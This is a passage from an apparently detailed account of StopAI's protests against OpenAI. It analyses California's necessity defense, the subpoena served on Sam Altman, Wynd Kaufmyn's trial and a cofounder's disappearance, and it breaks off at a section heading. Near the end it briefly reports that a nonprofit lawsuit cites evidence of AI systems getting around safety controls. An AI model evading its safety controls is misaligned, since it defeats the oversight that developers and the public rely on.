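KQED reported that the defendants admitted obstructing OpenAI's business, so the main dispute was over whether they had a good enough reason. The admission was not a guilty plea, and prosecutors still had to prove every part of every offense, including parts it did not cover, such as where the property line ran and what the officers had ordered.

The admission was also strange because the offices were closed. A defendant who only wanted to be acquitted would have stressed that it was Saturday and that the chain had not interfered with anything. The StopAI defendants could not comfortably say this, because they wanted to argue that they had acted to save lives, and a blockade that had not interfered with OpenAI's work could hardly have saved any.

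## The necessity defense and the risk of extinction

The defendants wanted to use the necessity defense, under which a court can acquit someone who broke the law to prevent something worse. StopAI argued in the notice for the January 2025 trial date that the blockades were justified "because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone".

The standard examples of the necessity defense are easy to accept. *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, includes a prisoner who flees a burning jail, a person lost in the woods who takes food from a cabin to survive, and a crew that mutinies because the ship seems unfit to sail. It also mentions a San Francisco case in which a city official blew up a house in 1849 to stop a fire from spreading. The state's supreme court later ruled that he did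 not owe the owner for it.

In each case the crime itself dealt with the danger, which is hard to say of a padlock on a closed office.

### A defense made by judges

No California statute creates a general necessity defense. Judges developed it, starting in 1974 with the case of Lovercamp, an inmate who escaped from prison because other inmates were about to attack her sexually. The court let her raise the defense under strict conditions, including that she had no time to complain to the authorities or had already complained without result, and that she reported to them as soon as she was safe.

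In 1983 another court extended the defense to a man named Pena, who had driven drunk to follow a police officer. The officer had searched Pena's girlfriend in odd circumstances and was driving her home, and Pena thought she might be in danger. The court listed six requirements for the defense, which are close to the ones California uses now.

Some judges thought this had gone too far. The California Court of Appeal's *In re Weller* (1985) left open whether the defense was part of California law, and two of the three judges asked the legislature to settle the question, which it still hasn't done. Later courts have accepted that the defense exists but treat it as a narrow exception. They describe it as a public policy decision not to punish someone even though prosecutors have proved the crime.

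### What a defendant has to prove

The standard wording for jurors is in the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). A defendant must prove that:

1. they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else;
2. they had no adequate legal alternative;
3. their acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided;
4. they actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
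5. a reasonable person would have believed this too;
6. they did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. A defendant who claims necessity then has to show that each of the six requirements was more likely met than not, a lower standard called preponderance of the evidence.

Duress would have been easier to prove, because a defendant need only raise a reasonable doubt, but it applies to people who commit a crime because someone threatens them, and nobody had threatened StopAI's members to make them chain a door. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3402. Duress or Threats* refers judges to the necessity defense instead if the threat is of future harm or if nobody demanded the crime.

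A judge can also keep the necessity defense from the jury. The defense usually makes an "offer of proof", a summary of the evidence it wants to present. The judge assumes this evidence is true and decides whether a reasonable jury could find all six items proved. If the evidence falls short on any of them, the judge can refuse to instruct the jury on the defense and exclude testimony that bears only on necessity.

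The judge can therefore reject the defense without deciding whether AI is dangerous. In *Weller*, anti-nuclear protesters had trespassed at Lockheed, which was developing the Trident missile, to hand leaflets to its employees. They offered testimony from a former Lockheed design leader that Trident made nuclear war imminent. The California Court of Appeal could reject their defense without disagreeing with him, because it thought the protesters had legal ways to oppose the missile. StopAI's defense could have failed for the same reason even if Geoffrey Hinton had testified for it.

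### A danger without a date

Disagreement about the probability of extinction is the smaller problem for StopAI. The defendant has to show that an emergency probably existed, but the disaster itself can be less likely than not. A one-in-ten chance that a building will explode this afternoon is an emergency. Pena only thought that his girlfriend might be in danger, and the court still said a jury should have considered his defense. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent would probably be high enough if it referred to the next hour.

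But it refers to the next three decades, and California courts require the harm to be imminent. In *People v. Weber* (1984), an appeal by anti-nuclear protesters who had blocked streets and trespassed, the San Diego Superior Court held that necessity does not cover "a cause or a potentiality". The judges answered the argument that nuclear war was a matter of survival by saying that hunger is too, yet hungry people may not loot markets. The comparison is a bit unfair, since stealing food to avoid starving is a classic example of necessity, but there is a difference between a person who is starving now and the general fact that people go hungry.

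StopAI faced a more recent obstacle in *People v. Hsiung*, which the California Court of Appeal issued on 30 April 2026, shortly before Wynd Kaufmyn's trial. Wayne Hsiung cofounded Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group that enters farms without permission to film the animals and take away sick ones. He organized one of these "open rescues" at an egg farm in 2018, with several hundred activists, and advised the people who carried out another at a duck farm in 2019. The trial judge refused to let him argue necessity.

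The appeal judges agreed with the refusal. They used a dictionary definition of "emergency" as an unforeseen combination of circumstances that calls for immediate action. Hsiung's group had consulted lawyers, hired a vet, trained its volunteers and timed the rescues to fit an activist conference. In the judges' view, people who plan that carefully are not responding to an emergency. StopAI also planned its blockade, and announced it, so its necessity defense faces the same objection.

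A decent answer to this is that an emergency can be foreseen, as when a flood arrives that forecasters predicted a week earlier. *Hsiung* itself cites the 1998 case of Eichorn, a homeless man who slept in a park because he had nowhere else to go. The court said a jury should have been able to consider necessity, although his need to sleep was foreseeable. *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026) quotes Christopher Berry, a lawyer for the Nonhuman Rights Project, who argues that cruelty does not stop being an emergency because it is ongoing.

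StopAI can also argue that if nobody can switch off a superintelligence once it exists, the last chance to stop it comes before the harm is visible. By analogy, someone who finds a burning fuse should cut it even if the bomb won't explode for an hour, and a court would be foolish to insist on waiting until the final minute.

But someone who sees a burning fuse can tell roughly how long it is. StopAI had no comparable evidence that 22 February 2025 was close to the last chance to act. Kaufmyn's own estimate, nine months later, was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, which left time for action on many other days. Eichorn, by contrast, faced losing sleep that same night. The law judges a defendant by what was reasonable to believe at the time, so it doesn't count against Kaufmyn that extinction had not happened when the jury met sixteen months later, though the jurors would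 have found that hard to ignore.

### Voting, lobbying and suing

Many protesters' necessity defenses have failed because they could not show that they had no adequate legal alternative, and StopAI's case looks weakest on this point. The Lockheed protesters had already tried leafleting and political campaigning. They compared themselves to a prisoner whose complaints get nowhere, but the California Court of Appeal replied that a prison is not a democracy. It held that in a free society neither politics nor lawful protest is "an exhaustible remedy for an unwise policy decision", so protesters can fail for decades and still have a legal alternative.

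StopAI can try to argue that its case is different because Trident was national defense policy made by elected officials, whereas no legislature voted for OpenAI to build AGI. *Hsiung* suggests that this would not help much, because the targets in that case were private farms. The judges pointed out that California law let Hsiung swear a complaint before a magistrate, who would have to issue a search warrant if satisfied that cruelty was taking place. Hsiung said he had gone to the authorities dozens of times, but there was no evidence that he had sworn such a complaint.

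No similar law lets a citizen get a warrant against an AI company for endangering humanity. A private lawsuit looks unpromising too, because courts usually require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, and everyone on Earth shares the risk of extinction. Even a plaintiff with a specific grievance may not be allowed to present evidence about extinction. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI reached a jury in Oakland in 2026, and NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the federal judge barred Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, from discussing extinction as an expert witness. Although that was a civil case about other issues, the ruling supports StopAI's complaint that nobody would hear its evidence.

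Legislation was a better route. In September 2024, five days after StopAI's second blockade, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. A defense lawyer could call the veto proof that politics had failed, but a prosecutor could answer that the bill had just passed both houses, so lobbying was working and the next bill might become law.

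The defense's best reply is that an alternative is not adequate if it would take ten years and everyone will be dead in three. This is a sensible reading of "adequate", and the strict rule in *Weller* doesn't account for it well. Legislatures can eventually fix almost anything, including fire safety in prisons, but nobody expects an inmate to wait for legislation before escaping a burning jail.

StopAI's own plan weakens this reply. The barricades were meant to start a mass movement, which would still have had to win legislation. If there was time for two men blocking a gate to start such a movement, there was also time to lobby. Protesting on the sidewalk, as police had offered, was another legal alternative, at least for anyone who only wanted attention.

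In 1985, anti-nuclear protesters in Costa Mesa tried to use the necessity defense and were refused. They had blocked busloads of defense contractors at a hotel, and they argued that only getting arrested could bring enough attention to nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear-Weapons Protesters Lose Bid to Use Special Defense* (1985), they had sought arrest mainly to put the weapons issue on trial. The first judge seemed almost sorry to refuse them. He invited their lawyer to appeal and told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that a municipal judge shouldn't be "breaking new ground on the issue". A higher judge also refused to allow the defense.

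### What a padlock could prevent

Under California's jury instruction, the defendant must have acted "to prevent" the harm, and a reasonable person must have thought the act necessary to prevent it. The federal test more explicitly requires defendants to have reasonably expected a "direct causal relationship" between their actions and the harm they wanted to avert. Under either test, StopAI has to explain how sitting in front of a closed office could prevent AI from killing people.

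*Antinuclear Demonstrations and the Necessity Defense*, a law review article, describes a 1977 protest at the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant, which had been shut down for weeks and was about to refuel and restart. Protesters blocked the entrance to keep it from running again, and a jury convicted them of trespass. Vermont's supreme court upheld the refusal to let them argue necessity, mainly because the danger was not imminent. They still had a better case than StopAI that their blockade could prevent the harm, since a plant can't restart if workers and fuel can't get in, while OpenAI's models were in data centers elsewhere.

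StopAI's members could argue that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction is worth a great deal, and the arithmetic looks persuasive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and a blockade lowers this by one in a billion, to 9.9999999%. With eight billion people alive, that saves eight lives on average, and the blockade takes only a padlock and some police time. A man who steals a rowing boat to reach a drowning child, with a 5% chance of getting there in time, saves 0.05 of a life on average. By expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, the blockade is 160 times better.

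A court would much rather acquit the man in the boat than the blockaders. The child will die within minutes, there is no time to call anyone, and if he reaches her, taking the boat will have saved her. His chances are poor, but a reasonable person would still think he needed to try. The blockade's eight lives are an average over possible futures, and in nearly all of them the blockade makes no difference. If AI was otherwise going to kill everyone, the blockade would prevent it one time in 100 million.

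The one-in-a-billion figure is also invented, as any such number would have to be. Perhaps the blockade annoyed a sympathetic legislator and raised the risk by two in a billion, which would mean sixteen more deaths on average. Or perhaps an afternoon of phone calls to legislators would have lowered the risk by two in a billion. In that case, this legal option would have been twice as effective as the blockade, and the blockade wasn't necessary even by StopAI's own arithmetic.

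Courts have good reason to be wary of this sort of calculation, because people could use it to excuse almost any crime. Someone who believed that slowing OpenAI would put a more reckless company in the lead could use the same calculation to justify locking StopAI's members in their house.

StopAI might reply that no single act wins a political struggle, and that people should judge a campaign of blockades as a whole. That may be right about activism, but a criminal jury has to decide whether a particular person needed to do a particular thing. The whole campaign up to that point also consisted of a few short sit-ins.

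### Harm, belief and blame

The defendants have a stronger case on the remaining elements. The jury only has to compare the danger StopAI created with the danger it avoided, and blocking a door is trivial next to human extinction. Prosecutors could say that a chained door is dangerous in a fire, which is true and probably why some jurors would dislike the blockade. Their better argument is that if the blockade avoided no danger, even the small danger it created was greater.

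Prosecutors could also argue that OpenAI's work was legal and so could not be an "evil". California courts have accepted a version of this argument. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), protesters had shut down a family planning clinic to prevent abortions. The California Court of Appeal held that a woman's exercise of her constitutional right to end a pregnancy could not count as a significant evil, however strongly the protesters felt. In a later case, a woman who hoarded dozens of cats to save them from euthanasia also lost, because state law expressly allowed shelters to put cats down.

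*Garziano* does not settle the matter for AI, because no court has found a constitutional right to build AGI and no law authorizes the evil StopAI complains of, which is everybody dying. The cat case is a greater threat to the defense because it suggests that judges should not use necessity to override a choice the legislature has already made. When StopAI chained the doors in February 2025, California had made no clear choice about AGI. That September it passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law helps protesters a little by treating catastrophic risk as a legitimate worry. But it also shows that the state considered the danger and chose transparency instead of a ban, so anyone who blocks OpenAI's doors now has a harder case.

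Under the instruction, the defendants must have believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm. The evidence on this is mixed, because StopAI had described its barricades both as a way to stop AGI and as a way to get on the news. It would be easy to show that the defendants sincerely feared extinction, but that wouldn't prove they believed a blockade would prevent it.

Whether a reasonable person would have agreed is an even harder question. Warnings from Hinton and Sam Altman make it reasonable to worry, and a defendant doesn't need to prove the group's claim of a 99% chance of extinction. But neither man recommended blocking doors, and a reasonable person would probably ask whether a blockade would still reduce the risk once the office opened on Monday.

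StopAI clearly did not contribute to the emergency, since it builds no AI. Kaufmyn taught computer science at a community college for 40 years, but that does not count as contributing to it.

### Breaking one law to protest something else

California courts have mostly rejected protesters' necessity claims case by case, but in *Schoon* the Ninth Circuit ruled out the defense for a whole category of protest. The case began in December 1989, when about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood on the walls and chanted against US involvement in El Salvador's civil war. Three of them appealed their convictions because the trial judge had refused to consider necessity.

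The court distinguished direct from indirect civil disobedience. Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters were breaking the very rule they objected to, so their protest was direct. It is also direct to physically stop a law from causing a specific harm. The court's example was a city that orders a suspected carcinogen put into its drinking water, and protesters who block the delivery. The people in Tucson had no objection to the laws against obstructing a tax office, so theirs was indirect. The court ruled that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, for reasons that track three parts of the federal test:

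- **The balance of harms.** A policy that elected officials lawfully adopted is not a harm in the eyes of the law, so any crime committed to end it does more harm than good.
- **Cause and effect.** Blocking a tax office does not stop killings in El Salvador. Congress would first have to change its mind, and the protesters don't control Congress.
- **Legal alternatives.** People can always petition Congress, however unlikely it is to listen.

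The court chose not to base its ruling on imminence because it thought protesters might sometimes face a truly imminent harm. Even if StopAI had proved that extinction was imminent, the ruling would still have applied.

StopAI's blockades don't fit the categories neatly. They resemble blocking the truck with the carcinogen in that the group was protesting against a company and blocked its entrance. Shutting the door would have been direct action, and probably justified, if an engineer had been about to walk in and start a machine that would kill everyone. But the chain stopped nothing, and the group was counting on publicity to make the government act, which is very close to what happened in Tucson.

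The reasoning about harm fits StopAI less well, because Congress had not adopted a policy of building AGI. The point about legal alternatives is too broad. The court accepted that alternatives must be reasonable, but held that the mere possibility of Congress acting always qualifies. One of the three judges, Ferdinand Fernandez, agreed that the protesters should lose but did not endorse a total ban on the defense. He also doubted that necessity is only a matter of weighing harms against benefits, as the majority had assumed, and thought it might depend on what conduct is right in the circumstances.

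*Schoon* does not bind California courts, because the Ninth Circuit was interpreting the federal necessity defense in a prosecution for federal offenses. StopAI's members faced state charges, and California's courts decide what California's defenses mean. They can adopt the Ninth Circuit's reasoning if they find it convincing, but a San Francisco judge could let a jury consider necessity without defying *Schoon*. In practice this freedom is more limited than it sounds, since *Weller* had reached nearly the same conclusion six years earlier. Two of the three judges in *Weller* joined a separate opinion that no such defense, "by whatever name", was available to people who trespass to protest government policy.

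The Ninth Circuit wrote that these cases are really about "gaining notoriety for a cause", and that protesters use the defense to get their politics discussed in court. StopAI had told the public that it wanted a trial for that purpose. The court also thought it kinder to rule the defense out completely, because leaving it theoretically available "sets a trap for the unwary civil disobedient". That worry seems justified, since StopAI's founders went into their first blockades hoping to win with this defense, and the California cases gave them little reason to expect that they would.

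### The Delta 5 and the juries of Washington State

Climate activists have done better in Washington State. In September 2014, five people later known as the Delta 5 blocked a rail yard in Everett, north of Seattle, for eight hours to protest oil trains and climate change. Before their trial, Judge Anthony Howard said they could use the necessity defense. Seattle Weekly called this the first time an American court had applied the defense to climate change.

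The jury spent most of a week hearing from experts on climate, energy policy and hazardous materials, as well as a doctor and a whistleblower from the railway. Then the judge changed his mind, deciding that the defendants had had legal alternatives, and told the jurors to disregard all the expert testimony. They convicted the five of trespassing but acquitted them of blocking a train. Nobody went to jail, and the acquittal meant the railway could not make the defendants pay for the delay.

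Tim DeChristopher, a climate activist who was in the courtroom, wrote that jurors had been "powerfully moved" by the evidence. He also wrote that, according to another activist, one juror would definitely have acquitted the defendants if the jury had been instructed on necessity. These accounts are secondhand and come from the defendants' supporters. The split verdict is better evidence that the testimony affected the jurors, but they may have thought that prosecutors hadn't proved the train charge.

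Washington's higher courts were later more open to the necessity defense than the judge in Everett had been. In 2019 a state appeals court overturned the burglary conviction of Ken Ward, who had closed a valve on an oil pipeline, because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity. In 2021 the state's supreme court ruled for George Taylor, a pastor who had blocked a railway line in Spokane. It held that a protester who has tried the legal alternatives and found them useless can ask a jury to decide whether those alternatives were reasonable.

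This is the opposite of California's answer in *Weller*, which treats political action as an alternative that is always available. Unlike California's test, Washington's standard instruction does not list an emergency as a separate element, and it covers crimes that "minimize" a harm as well as ones that avoid it. StopAI would have had a real chance of reaching a jury with this defense in Seattle. It would still have needed to show that the blockade helped reduce the danger, which is harder to argue for locking a lobby than for closing a pipeline valve.

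Presenting the necessity defense to a jury doesn't guarantee an acquittal either. A Massachusetts jury acquitted Amy Carter, the former president's daughter, the activist Abbie Hoffman and 13 others who had protested against CIA recruiters in the 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Opens Door to Rare Strategy by Attorney for Campus Protesters* treats their success with the defense as an exception. The protesters in *Weber* had two separate trials, one with a necessity instruction and one without, and both juries convicted. The San Diego Superior Court remarked that the defense might not matter as much as the protesters thought.

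The appeal judges did, however, order new sentences for three of those protesters. The trial judge had given them much harsher sentences, complaining that they had used the court's time to influence public opinion. The appeal judges ruled that a judge may not punish people for insisting on a jury trial, even if the defense they raise is frivolous. StopAI's members could therefore argue necessity without getting extra jail time merely for doing so.

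### An honest mistake about the law

Hsiung lost his necessity argument but got two of his three convictions overturned. He had also claimed that he honestly *believed* necessity made the rescues legal. He had some evidence of that belief, since a criminal law professor had given him a written opinion before the egg farm action, which he carried with him and referred the owner to.

Mistakes about the law usually don't excuse a crime, but they can matter when prosecutors have to prove specific intent. Hsiung's charges included conspiracy and, under section 602(k), trespass with intent to interfere with a business. The California Court of Appeal ruled that his belief in necessity, even if wrong, was relevant to whether he had the criminal intent for those charges, and that the trial judge should have let the jury hear about it.

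The ruling mattered for StopAI because section 602(k) was one of the charges against Kaufmyn. It came from the appeals district that includes San Francisco, and trial courts across the state have to follow such published decisions. So even if a judge refused to give a necessity instruction, a defendant could still try to tell the jury about the risk of extinction to explain why she had thought the blockade was legal.

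California's attorney general objected strongly. Roemer quotes his office as saying that "a belief in necessity is now a defense" and that the ruling turns a defendant's own moral code into an excuse. The first complaint has some force, because a person who sits down to keep workers out of a building intends to interfere with the business, whatever she thinks the law says. The second goes too far, because a defendant must have been mistaken about the law, and believing that a crime is morally right is not a legal mistake. Both sides asked the state's supreme court to review the case, and the Supreme Court of California's *Results from the petition conference of 7/29/2026* (2026) shows that it denied the petitions and a request to stop other courts from citing the decision.

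The evidence that StopAI's members had made an honest mistake would have been mixed. Guido Reichstadter had claimed a right of necessity in February 2025, but Sam Kirchner had called the blockade civil disobedience. A judge can refuse the instruction if the defendant knew facts that made the belief wholly unreasonable. Knowing that anti-nuclear protesters had been losing this argument for four decades might count.

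The ruling also applies only to crimes that require a specific intent. Hsiung's third conviction, for refusing to leave the farm when told to, stood.

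## The subpoena of Sam Altman and the plan to put AI on trial

To argue necessity, the defendants needed evidence that AI was dangerous, and they wanted Sam Altman to provide some of it under oath. On the evening of Monday 3 November 2025, an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office served him with a subpoena in front of a nearly full theater. The office, a city agency, represents people who cannot afford a private lawyer, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*.

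### The man in the second row

Altman was at the Sydney Goldstein Theater to talk with Steve Kerr, head coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team. The best account is *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr* (Simon and Council, 2025), by two reporters from the news site SFGATE who were in the audience. Moments after the speakers sat down, a man left his second-row seat and jumped onto the stage, holding out a piece of paper. He mentioned the public defender's office and said he had a subpoena for Altman.

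The moderator, Manny Yekutiel, got up to stop him, took the paper, and passed it over Altman's shoulder to a security official, who walked away with it. Altman stayed in his chair. The audience booed as guards led the man out. Nobody had mentioned StopAI, so they were probably booing a stranger who had rushed the stage rather than the group. Yekutiel told SFGATE that he had suspected a stunt.

The Public Defender's Office confirmed the next day that the subpoena was real. Its spokesperson, Valerie Ibarra, said investigators had already tried several times to serve it at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal. That may explain why they served it on stage, where Altman was scheduled to appear. StopAI announced on X that "our public defender" had served him, but the man was an investigator, not a lawyer. Frank Landymore wrote in Futurism that it happened on a Tuesday,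 but the reporters who were there agree it was Monday.

Altman never touched the subpoena. Simon and Council point out that California treats people as served even if they refuse to take the document. There is no sign that the later dispute depended on whether Altman had refused it, though his lawyers might have argued that he hadn't, because Yekutiel got to it first.

The subpoena ordered Altman to appear as a witness at the criminal trial. According to StopAI's post, the trial would cover both the blocked doors and the blocked road, so it included the 2024 blockades as well as the chained doors of February 2025. Ibarra described Altman only as "a potential witness in a pending criminal case", but Guido Reichstadter told KQED that Altman would have to testify "to the fact that he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity". A subpoena could have made Altman answer questions about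 this, but he would presumably have denied it.

OpenAI did not respond when KQED asked for comment that December, and Altman's attorney, Gabriel Bronshteyn, declined to comment.

### From the motion to the quashing

California allows a defendant's lawyer to issue a trial subpoena without a judge's approval, so serving Altman in the theater didn't require a court to find his testimony relevant. Altman's lawyers raised the question of relevance when they asked the court to quash the subpoena.

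On 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista ruled that the trial judge should decide whether Altman had to testify. This was sensible, because his testimony would matter mainly if the jury could consider a necessity defense, and the trial judge would have to rule on that anyway.

A judge quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF, apparently the only outlet to report it. Its article, published when Wynd Kaufmyn's trial opened in June 2026, does not name the judge or give reasons for the ruling. KQED described the matter as undecided on 5 December, so the ruling probably came later that month. The month is a little uncertain, because the Gazetteer SF article also says Sam Kirchner disappeared in December, but he disappeared in November.

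Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she and her legal team "do hope to reissue the subpoena". She added that if the judge allowed the necessity defense, it would be "more than appropriate" to put Altman on the stand. This suggests that the December ruling did not permanently rule out his testimony, and perhaps that the judge quashed the subpoena because the court had not yet allowed the defense, though both are guesses based on a defendant's remarks.

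It is also unclear which defendant the subpoena was for, though the legal question was the same either way. Kaufmyn said her own attorney had issued it, and her attorney in June 2026 was Rose Mishaan. Public defenders usually represent only one of several defendants in a case, because the defendants' interests may conflict. The public defender's office could therefore have been acting for another defendant, or Kaufmyn may have changed lawyers.

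### When a chief executive has to testify

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to compel witnesses, including the heads of large companies, to testify in their favor. But the US Supreme Court held in 1982 that a defendant who complains of losing a witness must plausibly show that the testimony would have been favorable and material, meaning that it could have affected the outcome. California's Evidence Code also limits trials to relevant evidence, which it defines as evidence that tends to prove or disprove a disputed fact that matters to the case. A judge can still exclude relevant evidence that would waste too much time or confuse the jury.

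In 1992 a California appeals court ruled that someone suing a large company generally can't question its president before trial without showing that the president has unique or superior personal knowledge of the matter. Otherwise, they have to start with employees who were closer to the events. The rule does not govern criminal trials, but a judge considering a subpoena for Altman would naturally ask why Altman himself had to testify.

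Altman would have been a poor witness to the blockade, since nobody has suggested he was there that Saturday. He could perhaps have told the jury whether the chain had interfered with OpenAI's business, but a guard or a building manager would have known more. Each fact the defendants conceded about what happened at the doors also left less in dispute for him to testify about.

Altman did testify before a jury in May 2026, in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI. KQED's *Sam Altman defends himself from Elon Musk accusations in OpenAI trial* reports that he told jurors Musk had tried to wrest control of the company from the others before leaving in 2018. Altman was a party to that case and had taken part in the disputed events, neither of which was true in StopAI's case.

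If the judge allowed the necessity defense, the jury would have to consider how dangerous AI was, which would make Altman's views on it relevant. Altman runs OpenAI, which StopAI was accusing, and he knew things about its unreleased models that no outside expert could know.

Calling Altman to testify would also have solved a hearsay problem, because he could have repeated his "lights out for all of us" warning on the witness stand. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Without his testimony, the defense could have used the remark to explain why Kaufmyn was afraid, because that use doesn't depend on the remark being true. Using it to prove that AI could kill everyone would have been harder. The hearsay rule has an exception for statements by the opposing party, but in a criminal case that party is the state, not the company that called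 the police.

Still, a judge could reasonably have refused to call him even then. Independent experts could describe the danger, as Stuart Russell did at Kaufmyn's trial. Altman might also have hurt the defense, since he would probably have told jurors that OpenAI took safety seriously and that padlocking its lobby had protected nobody. And his testimony could not have fixed the necessity claim's main weakness, which was that the protesters had legal alternatives.

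The *Hsiung* ruling on honest mistakes about the law didn't help much with the subpoena either, because Kaufmyn was the obvious person to testify about Kaufmyn's own beliefs.

### Getting arrested to get a hearing

StopAI's plan makes more sense as a way to publicize its case than as a way to win an acquittal. Altman could ignore whatever members said about him at a lawful rally, but once they were prosecuted, they could subpoena him. They could also get lawyers and investigators at public expense if they could not afford their own, and a trial would require twelve jurors to listen to them. Reichstadter correctly told KQED that the blockades "are the reason why Sam Altman was served a subpoena".

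The plan to put AI on trial depended on the District Attorney continuing to prosecute. Prosecutors could have dropped the charges at any point, which would have spared the protesters punishment but also ended the subpoena, a defeat for those who wanted a trial.

The best argument for the plan is that Altman would have had to answer questions under oath. Later that evening at the theater, he said AI "could go really wrong", and Gazetteer SF's *A table divided* reports that the audience laughed. In court, a lawyer could have asked him how wrong, how likely he thought it was, and what he had done about it. He could not have changed the subject, and a deliberate lie would have been perjury. His answers would have been useful to the public, since the statements StopAI quotes most often are short remarks that he never had to defend in detail.

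But a Senate committee questioned Altman under oath in May 2023, in public and without a blockade or any arrests. When a senator raised his earlier writing about the threat to humanity's existence, Altman replied mostly about jobs, though he later told the committee that the technology could go quite wrong. A good trial lawyer might have got more out of him, since senators get only a few minutes each.

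Goldman and KQED both say the subpoena made national headlines, and it gave StopAI a reason to tell people about the coming trial. But much of the interest came from seeing a famous man surprised on stage. The Daily Beast's headline, for example, was *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage*. A reader could enjoy the story without learning why StopAI thinks AGI can't be made safe.

StopAI also wanted a verdict, and it promised that the trial would be "the first time in human history" that "a jury of normal people" was asked about the threat of extinction from AI. That is plausible, since the judge in Musk's earlier trial, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had kept extinction scenarios from the jury. According to NTD, Musk's attorney Steve Molo protested that it was "more than a little ironic" to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jurors. Gonzalez Rogers replied that Russell could testify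 to the risks she had found credible.

The claim that a jury would be "asked about" extinction is more doubtful. Even with a necessity instruction, jurors only find the defendant guilty or not guilty on each charge, and they give no reasons. One juror might vote to acquit because the property line was unclear, while another might think AI will probably kill everyone but still vote to convict because the protesters could have stood on the sidewalk. An acquittal would have been good publicity for StopAI, but it would not have established what the jurors believed about the risk from AI.

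The defendants admitted the blockade so that the jury would have only their reasons for it to argue about. If the judge let jurors consider necessity, most of the trial would be about AI, and Kaufmyn guessed in June 2026 that it would take about ten days. If the judge refused, the defendants would have conceded much of the prosecution's case and have little left to say. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she was willing to accept the consequences and was "just focused on getting the message out".

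### Problems with using a criminal court

Judges know about this strategy, and some try hard to stop it. In England, Judge Silas Reid has often forbidden environmental protesters to tell jurors that climate change was their motive. Prospect's *Sending climate protesters to prison shows the law is an ass* reports that Reid jailed David Nixon for two months for contempt of court after Nixon ignored the order. Two others got seven weeks. Reid explained that such defendants hope jurors will see the case "in a moral way rather than in a legal way".

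He was probably right about what they hoped. But jailing people for explaining themselves seems excessive, and it is strange to ask jurors to judge someone while hiding why she acted. An American judge who excludes the necessity defense may still let a defendant briefly say what she was protesting. StopAI wanted much more than that. It hoped to justify the blockade with days of evidence about AI.

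A better reason to keep such evidence out is that the prosecution might not challenge it. A San Francisco prosecutor can win by proving that the defendant sat on private property and wouldn't move, so she has little reason to prepare a case on the probability of human extinction. The jury might hear several alarming experts and nobody who disagreed with them, which would make its verdict a poor test of whether they were right. The jury also can't order OpenAI to do anything, so OpenAI would carry on as before even if Kaufmyn were acquitted.

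The slowness of the courts was especially a problem for StopAI. Kaufmyn feared that extinction could be as little as a year away, yet she waited longer than that for her trial. People who think they have so little time should be reluctant to spend it waiting for a court date, although they could campaign in other ways in the meantime.

Losing at trial is another risk. After the jury convicted Kaufmyn, San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict sent "a resounding message" against protesters who "endanger public safety as a means to an end". She was talking about the group's methods and did not mention its warnings about AI, but news reports can easily blur the two. In Israel, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reported that the jury was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. Someone skimming that could conclude that jurors had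 weighed the fear itself and found it unconvincing.

Michael Foley, who prosecuted the case, thanked the jurors for staying focused on the facts and the governing law. If they did, their verdict is very weak evidence of their opinion of AI. A judge made a similar point when sentencing protesters in a case over the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Bobbie Stein, a San Francisco defense lawyer, the judge told them, "You are not being sentenced for your beliefs". Stein thinks harsh sentences frighten protesters anyway, which is a fair concern but a separate question from what a jury believes.

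Kaufmyn took the verdict as more than a ruling on trespass. Gazetteer SF reported that she was surprised the jury had convicted her after hearing Russell, and that she said "it really made me disappointed in humans". It would have been inconsistent for StopAI to treat an acquittal as the public's judgment on AI but dismiss a conviction as a technicality about a sidewalk. The consistent position is that neither verdict would have settled much about the danger of AI.

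On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed a civil suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court, the same court that tried Kaufmyn. They want the court to freeze the development of the most advanced AI, citing cyberattacks and catastrophic risks, according to Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*. Civil plaintiffs can also demand documents and sworn testimony without anyone having to go to jail first, and if they win, a judge can order a company to stop an activity.

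The suit may well fail before any executive has to answer questions. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds its evidence of AI systems getting around safety controls credible but calls its claims about existential threats speculative. The companies will presumably press the second point. Still, a civil court could grant what the plaintiffs are asking for, which Kaufmyn's jury could not. The suit could also weaken the defense of anyone who blocks OpenAI's doors in the future, because prosecutors can cite it as a legal alternative.

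## November 2025: a cofounder disappears and OpenAI locks its offices

Sam Kirchner, a cofounder of StopAI, failed to appear in court on Friday 21 November 2025, the day Judge Maria Evangelista left the Altman subpoena for the trial judge to decide. By the end of the day there was a warrant for his arrest, StopAI had warned the police about him, and OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over fears that he would attack people there.

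The missed hearing, the warrant and the lockdown are well documented. Nearly all accounts of what Kirchner said and did that week come from other members of StopAI, mainly Matthew Hall, who says Kirchner hit him. A reporter tried to reach Kirchner for his side but could not, and no court has tested the allegations.

### The week before the hearing

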